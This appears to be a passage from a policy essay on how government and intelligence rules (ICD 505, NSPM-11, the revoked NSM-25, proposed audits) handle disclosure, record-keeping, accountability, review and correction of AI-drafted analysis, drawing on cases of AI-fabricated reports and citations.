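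The change leaves machine-drafted analysis less protected, because the warning rule has gone and no published rule has replaced it. NSPM-11 still holds commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but not for the accuracy of a report. It does require agencies to test AI systems and ensure that they are reliable.

The revocation can't explain the false report about the Chinese ship, which circulated in the spring, when NSM-25 was almost certainly still in force. The senators who wrote about the case nevertheless criticised the revocation. The framework's warning rule may well have applied to the report, because a chatbot had identified the cargo and AI had put the findings into the standard format. But the officials who planned the boarding did not know about the chatbot. Either the analyst broke the rule or it did not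 cover the case, perhaps because the chatbot was not part of a national security system or because the analyst had changed the text enough that the rule no longer applied.

ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a separate directive for the intelligence agencies, draws its authority from the National Security Act of 1947 and other sources, not from NSM-25. But it requires the agencies to adopt the framework's restrictions as a minimum, and it is unclear whether restrictions taken from a revoked document still apply. NSPM-11 requires agencies to update their own policies after the new guidance appears, which suggests that the old policies remain in force until then.

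Requirements set by Congress are more secure, because a president can't revoke a statute by memorandum. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, the director of national intelligence must have policies on documenting, auditing and testing AI. But these policies concern the systems agencies use, not the reports analysts draft with them.

### Telling readers about AI use

ICD 505 has the broadest disclosure rule. An agency must inform recipients, for example with a watermark, when its AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. This covers more drafts than the framework's warning did, because a report no longer rests solely on AI once an analyst has rewritten a few paragraphs, but AI may still have substantially influenced it.

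ICD 505 lets an agency leave out the notice if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. The directive also exempts AI that is free to the public and that no agency has modified, provided staff use it lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst could look up public information with a free chatbot and copy the answer into a report without having to include a notice. An error such as an invented football match could easily enter a report this way. Pasting classified intelligence into the same chatbot would presumably be unlawful, so the exemption would not apply.

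ICD 505 may not have covered the analyst in the ship case. It applies to the intelligence community as the National Security Act defines it, and that definition does not list combatant commands such as Special Operations Command.

ODNI also has a standard for citing open-source information. Federal News Network reports that it covers how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems. According to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*, the standard applies to analytic products that agencies disseminate and includes guidance on assessing a source's credibility. A citation helps a reviewer more than a notice on the cover because it identifies which claim came from a model.

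Analysts may be unable to disclose the use of AI because, as McMahon points out, they may not know about it. Agencies use AI to sort and process large amounts of data before anyone begins to write. For example, an analyst who quotes a colleague's summary of an intercepted message may not know that software translated the message. McMahon thinks the existing American standard on describing sources and methods could already cover a statement about AI's role in a report, but doubts that analysts could reliably declare every use.

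Governments can also require disclosure from the consultants they hire. After Deloitte cited invented studies in a report for Newfoundland and Labrador, a new clause in Canadian tender documents required bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", according to iAfrica. The clause lets the government assess the risks at any time before or after it awards the contract. iAfrica attributes the clause to "the Canadian government", but the faulty report was for a province, so it is unclear which contracts the clause covers.

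The clause covers only "intended" use, so a consultant who decides halfway through a project to draft a chapter with a model may have answered truthfully at the time of the bid. An honest answer would have given officials a reason to check the references before they accepted the report, though it would not have shown them that particular studies did not exist. The right to assess risks after the award would have given them a basis for questioning the consultant.

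In *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, an essay on fabricated research in official documents, Rachel George (2026) proposes clearer standards that reward disclosure. George thinks readers need enough information to decide how far to trust a text, but not the full history of prompts. A reward addresses a weakness in disclosure rules, since authors who admit to using AI usually lose trust. George does not specify the reward, but a manager could, for instance, review disclosed drafts faster than drafts whose origin the author can't explain.

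### Keeping a record of prompts and sources

An investigator needs the prompts, although a reader may not. The table shows a possible record for a sentence in a report on Norland.

| Entry | Example | What it could show after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Gemini, 5 May | Which other drafts may contain the same kind of error |
| Prompt | "Is Norland preparing an invasion?" | Whether the question suggested the answer |
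| Material supplied | Images from 4 May | Whether a number came from the images or from the model |
| Original output | "Twelve landing craft at Port Amsel" | Whether the model or the analyst made the mistake |
| Passage checked | Caption of the third image | Whether anyone compared the claim with its source |

ICD 505 requires parts of such a record. Agencies must keep data traceable from an AI system's input to its output "to the maximum extent practicable". They must also be able to audit their systems, and must enter each model in a central registry, which would help an agency find out which model an analyst used. The directive does not explicitly require anyone to save the prompt or the first answer, although an agency could reasonably interpret traceability to include both.

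Saving the answer matters because an investigator may not be able to reproduce it. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and an agency may have replaced the model by the time of an inquiry. For example, the Pentagon set a target in January of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026).

In Birmingham, a saved query could have shown how many of the police's claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot. But a record can prevent an error only if someone reads it before release. The last row of the table is the most useful for prevention because an empty entry shows a reviewer where to start.

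Keeping records of prompts and answers also has drawbacks. If the prompts contain classified intelligence, an agency has to protect them as carefully as the intelligence itself. Analysts may also ask fewer exploratory questions if they expect a manager to read them. An office could reduce both problems by keeping only the prompts and answers that contributed to the released text.

### Who answers for the text

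Under ICD 505, intelligence staff "remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from AI. Staff therefore cannot excuse an error by saying that a machine wrote the text, but the directive does not identify one responsible person when several have handled a report, as in the police case.

McMahon's report for the Belfer Center, published seven months before ODNI signed ICD 505, proposed a more specific duty for analysts who use generative AI to inform a judgement. They would have to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The report proposed adding a paragraph on this duty to the objectivity section of ICD 203, the American directive on analytic standards.

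ICD 505 has since covered responsibility in general terms, so McMahon's amendment would add the duty to explain. A manager can test whether an analyst meets that duty before releasing a report. In the ship case, a manager could have asked the analyst why the cargo belonged to a nuclear weapons programme. If the analyst could only cite the chatbot, and could not name the item and its use from the manifest, the manager would have stopped the report.

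The duty works only if somebody asks and the answer comes from the evidence. A model that has invented a conclusion can also write a convincing explanation for it, and the analyst may repeat it in good faith. McMahon cites research in which some office workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own and fell "asleep at the wheel". A manager should therefore ask to see the line in the manifest as well as to hear the reasoning.

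McMahon deliberately limited the amendment to assessments and judgements. Without that limit, analysts would have to answer for every translation and database search that a machine performed before they saw the material. But the limit leaves a gap when software misreads, say, a cargo manifest and the analyst reasons correctly from the wrong text, because the analyst can still explain the judgement. Someone else would have to answer for the software, and ICD 505 gives that task to each agency's chief AI officer, who oversees its AI systems.

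Staff who are responsible for AI-assisted work also need the power to refuse it, and ICD 505 says they must be able to challenge, reject or replace what an AI system recommends. An official who has an hour to approve a report with 88 cited claims formally has that power but too little time to use it.

ICD 505's policy section requires agencies to have procedures for reporting misuse of AI, but it sets no penalty for an analyst who releases a false claim from a machine. The sanction in NSPM-11 applies to vendors. An agency must end its contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless the agency grants a waiver of up to a year.

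In the known cases, the consequences have come from older rules on conduct and contracts. The police watchdog is investigating officers in the West Midlands force for possible misconduct, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government. In South Africa, the minister promised "consequence management for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance", iAfrica reports. This includes the people who should have checked the draft, which gives reviewers a reason to read drafts properly, but also a reason to refuse to sign anything off. An office that punishes reviewers therefore has to give them enough time to check.

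### Independent review before release

The revoked framework required independent review of the AI system, not of each draft. For a high-impact use, someone who had not helped develop the system was to evaluate it, as far as practicable. Such an evaluation is useful for choosing a tool, but it can't replace a check of the report, because even a good system makes mistakes. For example, if a system gets 99 claims in 100 right and its errors are independent, a report with 88 claims has a 59 per cent chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.99⁸⁸).

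ENISA's policy of April 2026 requires people to verify the references in the agency's public reports. Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law, had criticised the agency's earlier process in a comment quoted by iAfrica: "No mandatory verification step. No provenance checks. No clear rule for AI use." If staff check only that each source exists, they will miss the more common error, in which a real source does not support the claim.

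George proposes that governments audit the citations in research they commission before publishing it, much as they audit their accounts. Academic publishers already screen manuscripts through shared systems such as the STM Integrity Hub, and volunteers in the Black Spatula Project use AI to look for mistakes in published papers. Governments could automate much of the work in the same way.

Such an audit would have caught the six invented articles in South Africa's draft AI policy. Its success elsewhere would depend on what the auditors checked. In one study that George cites, GPT-4o invented about a fifth of its citations, and roughly another 45% were inaccurate. Auditors who checked only whether each work existed would have missed the inaccurate ones. They would probably also have missed the ship report and the invented football match, because an audit of references does not check claims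 that cite no source.

George also wants research tools to take claims from sources that a reader can open, and to show a gap when they find no source. This would make review easier, because the reviewer would know which claims had no source. It would not help with a planted story, because the tool would find a source for it.

The American military seems to have no common rule for reviewing machine-drafted analysis. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* summarises CNN's report, in which unnamed sources said that different parts of the government use different tools and have no shared standards for verifying the output. A defence official replied that the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Both statements could be true, since individual units may check carefully by their own methods. But the official did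 not describe a procedure, and checking the inputs would not show whether a chatbot had misread them. In March, an ODNI official told Defense One (2026) that the office was working to align systems and policies with the Pentagon, which could lead to a shared standard.

Some companies sell independent review. In *AI Report Validation*, the investigation firm Kroll advertises a service that checks either a whole report or specific claims the client has flagged. Kroll claims that AI reports often contain a story shaped to suit the client, false links between people with similar names, and the same few facts repeated so that the report looks thorough. Researchers have measured faults similar to some of these, but Kroll publishes no numbers, and it profits if clients distrust machine drafts. It has not shown that its investigators find more errors than a client's own staff would.

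The cheaper service can miss plausible errors because clients flag only the claims they already doubt. Nobody in the West Midlands force, for example, doubted that the match against West Ham had taken place. An intelligence agency would also have to clear an outside firm's staff before showing them a classified draft.

### Correction after release

ICD 505 requires agencies to have a process for responding when their AI produces inaccurate output. Users must know how to report problems, and the agency must deal with a system that performs worse than expected. These rules cover repairing the system, but the directive's policy section does not require the agency to find reports that already used the wrong output and inform their readers.

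That second task is harder. The report about the ship went to many parts of the military, and a reader who never learned of the correction could later cite it as evidence that China was supplying a nuclear programme. A useful correction would go to everyone who received the original and explain what was wrong and whether the conclusion still holds. For example:

> On 5 May this office reported twelve Norland landing craft at Port Amsel. They were at Port Velling, which is farther from the border. The office previously considered an invasion by the end of June likely and now considers it very unlikely.

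ICD 203 already requires American analysts to explain how a judgement differs from an earlier one. ENISA's public change log falls far short of that standard because it does not identify the footnotes that changed. South Africa went furthest by withdrawing its whole draft policy, which was possible because the policy had not yet taken effect.

A correction comes too late for some decisions. George notes that an American appeals court overturned an order that relied on invented cases, but no such procedure exists for a threat assessment that commanders have acted on. If troops had boarded the ship, a later correction could not have undone it. Correction rules are therefore a weak substitute for review when a report may lead to military action.

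### How the rules would have worked in practice

The following table separates binding rules from proposals and gives the consequence of breaking each one.

| Rule | Status | Who is bound | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to recipients and responsibility for AI-derived analysis (ODNI, ICD 505) | Binding, but partly tied to the revoked framework | Intelligence agencies and their staff | No penalty in the policy section |
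| Warning on AI-only reports (White House framework) | Revoked | Nobody since June 2026 | None |
| Reliable and tested AI systems (White House, NSPM-11) | Binding | National security agencies and their vendors | Repeat offenders among vendors lose contracts |
| Disclosure in Canadian tenders (iAfrica) | Condition of bidding | Consultants and other bidders | The government may assess the risk again |
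| Duty to explain a judgement (McMahon) | Proposal | American intelligence analysts, if ODNI adopts it | Not specified |
| Citation audits (George) | Proposal | Governments that adopt them | Not specified |

None of these rules governed the West Midlands Police, but a local rule on AI seems to have existed, since MPs saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. The police inspectorate has since made a few recommendations on AI.

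The next table shows what each kind of rule could have done about three of the errors, assuming people had followed it.

| Requirement | Cargo of the Chinese ship | Invented football match | South Africa's invented articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Commanders could have asked for the manifest earlier | The author could have asked for a fixture list | Officials could have checked the bibliography first |
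| Record | The signals intelligence and the web sources would have been separate | The force would have known at once where the match came from | The lack of an opened source would have been visible |
| Responsible person | The analyst would have had to explain the identification | The author would have had to produce a source | Someone would have had to vouch for the articles |
| Independent review | A specialist could have caught it | Anyone could have caught it in minutes | Anyone could have caught it in minutes |
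| Correction | Too late after a boarding | Little effect, because the ban rested on other claims | Withdrawal worked |

Independent review is the only rule that would have exposed all three errors without relying on a suspicious reader, but it is also the most expensive. Disclosure and records cost less and would have made the review quicker by showing the reviewer which claims came from a machine.

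No rule in the table would have corrected the most serious fault in the Birmingham assessment, the omission of intelligence about threats to the visiting supporters. To find such an omission, a reviewer needs access to the intelligence the author chose from, and none of these AI rules provides for that.

### The case for faster adoption

In its strategy of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon argues for lighter rules. It describes military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

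There is a good argument for this. A warning that arrives after an attack cannot help prevent it, however well its author checked it, and timeliness is one of the American analytic standards. People also misquote sources, so a human draft can contain errors even when it is written slowly. George, who wants more verification, agrees that AI can translate documents and compress months of research into minutes.

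Strict access rules may also fail to stop officials from using AI. If officials wait a year for an approved tool, some will use whatever is on their phones, and then the office has no record of the prompt and no control over the model. The unauthorised use of Copilot in the West Midlands is consistent with this pattern, although nobody has established why staff used it.

The argument supports giving staff the tools more strongly than it supports releasing their drafts unchecked. An office can approve a new model in a week and still require an analyst to compare each important claim with its source. The strategy neither requires nor forbids checking drafted analysis. A local rule requiring a second analyst to read each draft would not be statutory, though, so the board could in principle waive it.

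The strategy's measurements could weaken checking even without a waiver. The department will track how quickly it deploys AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions, and will base funding mainly on use and impact. A unit that does a support check may look slower than one that releases the draft without one. The strategy doesn't define "mission impact", which could include accuracy.

Replacing models quickly also complicates review, because newer models have not been reliably better at citing sources and each one needs fresh tests. ICD 505 also requires intelligence agencies to give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change to their AI that could seriously harm another agency's work. If the Pentagon deployed such a change to a shared system within 30 days of a model's release, it would have to give notice before the release to comply.

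Neither the strategy nor NSPM-11 offers evidence that delay is generally more dangerous than error. The answer depends on the decision. If *p* is the probability that a draft contains an error its readers would act on, *r* the share of such errors that a review catches, *L* the cost of acting on one, and *c* the cost of the review, including any delay, then a review is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

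Suppose 2 per cent of drafts contain such an error and a review catches half of them. One review in 100 then prevents a mistake, so reviewing is worthwhile if the harm from acting on the mistake would be more than 100 times the burden of a review. A wrong date in a routine report to Congress may require a short letter of apology, so a full review of every claim would be excessive. Mistakenly boarding a Chinese ship could get people killed, which justifies several hours of review unless the ship is about to escape.

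This supports light rules for routine drafts and strict ones for drafts that may lead to force, arrests or bans. The revoked framework made a similar distinction through its high-impact category, which included AI output used as a principal basis for decisions posing significant risks to national security. The replacement policy could restore this distinction. Under NSPM-11, that policy should be as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies. George describes those rules as favouring faster adoption but keeping minimum safeguards for high-impact systems.

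A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A contractor's reports could reveal that a model often misreads documents, but an analyst would still have to check what the model wrote about a particular ship.

### Whether the rules reduce errors

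No organisation appears to have published a test of whether its rule reduces errors in released reports. ICD 505 requires periodic audits of AI systems, which could produce useful data, but it requires only that agency staff be able to review the results. The experiments on link checkers and expert reviewers suggest that checking works under test conditions, but they do not show whether officials will check as carefully after many reports.

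McMahon proposed a permanent working group to study how AI affects the analytic standards and whether the tools improve analysis. McMahon also proposed a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. One committee would write scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool during a crisis, and a second would look for ways the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure.

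An agency could use those failures to test review rules. It would plant errors such as a wrong cargo, an invented event and a missing warning in realistic drafts, and assign the drafts at random to teams working under different rules. One team might have only an AI label, another a label and a record of sources, and a third both of these and an independent reviewer. The agency would then count how many errors remained and how many hours each team spent. It would have to withhold every draft from release and keep the teams from knowing which ones contained planted errors, since people who expect a test may read more carefully than usual.
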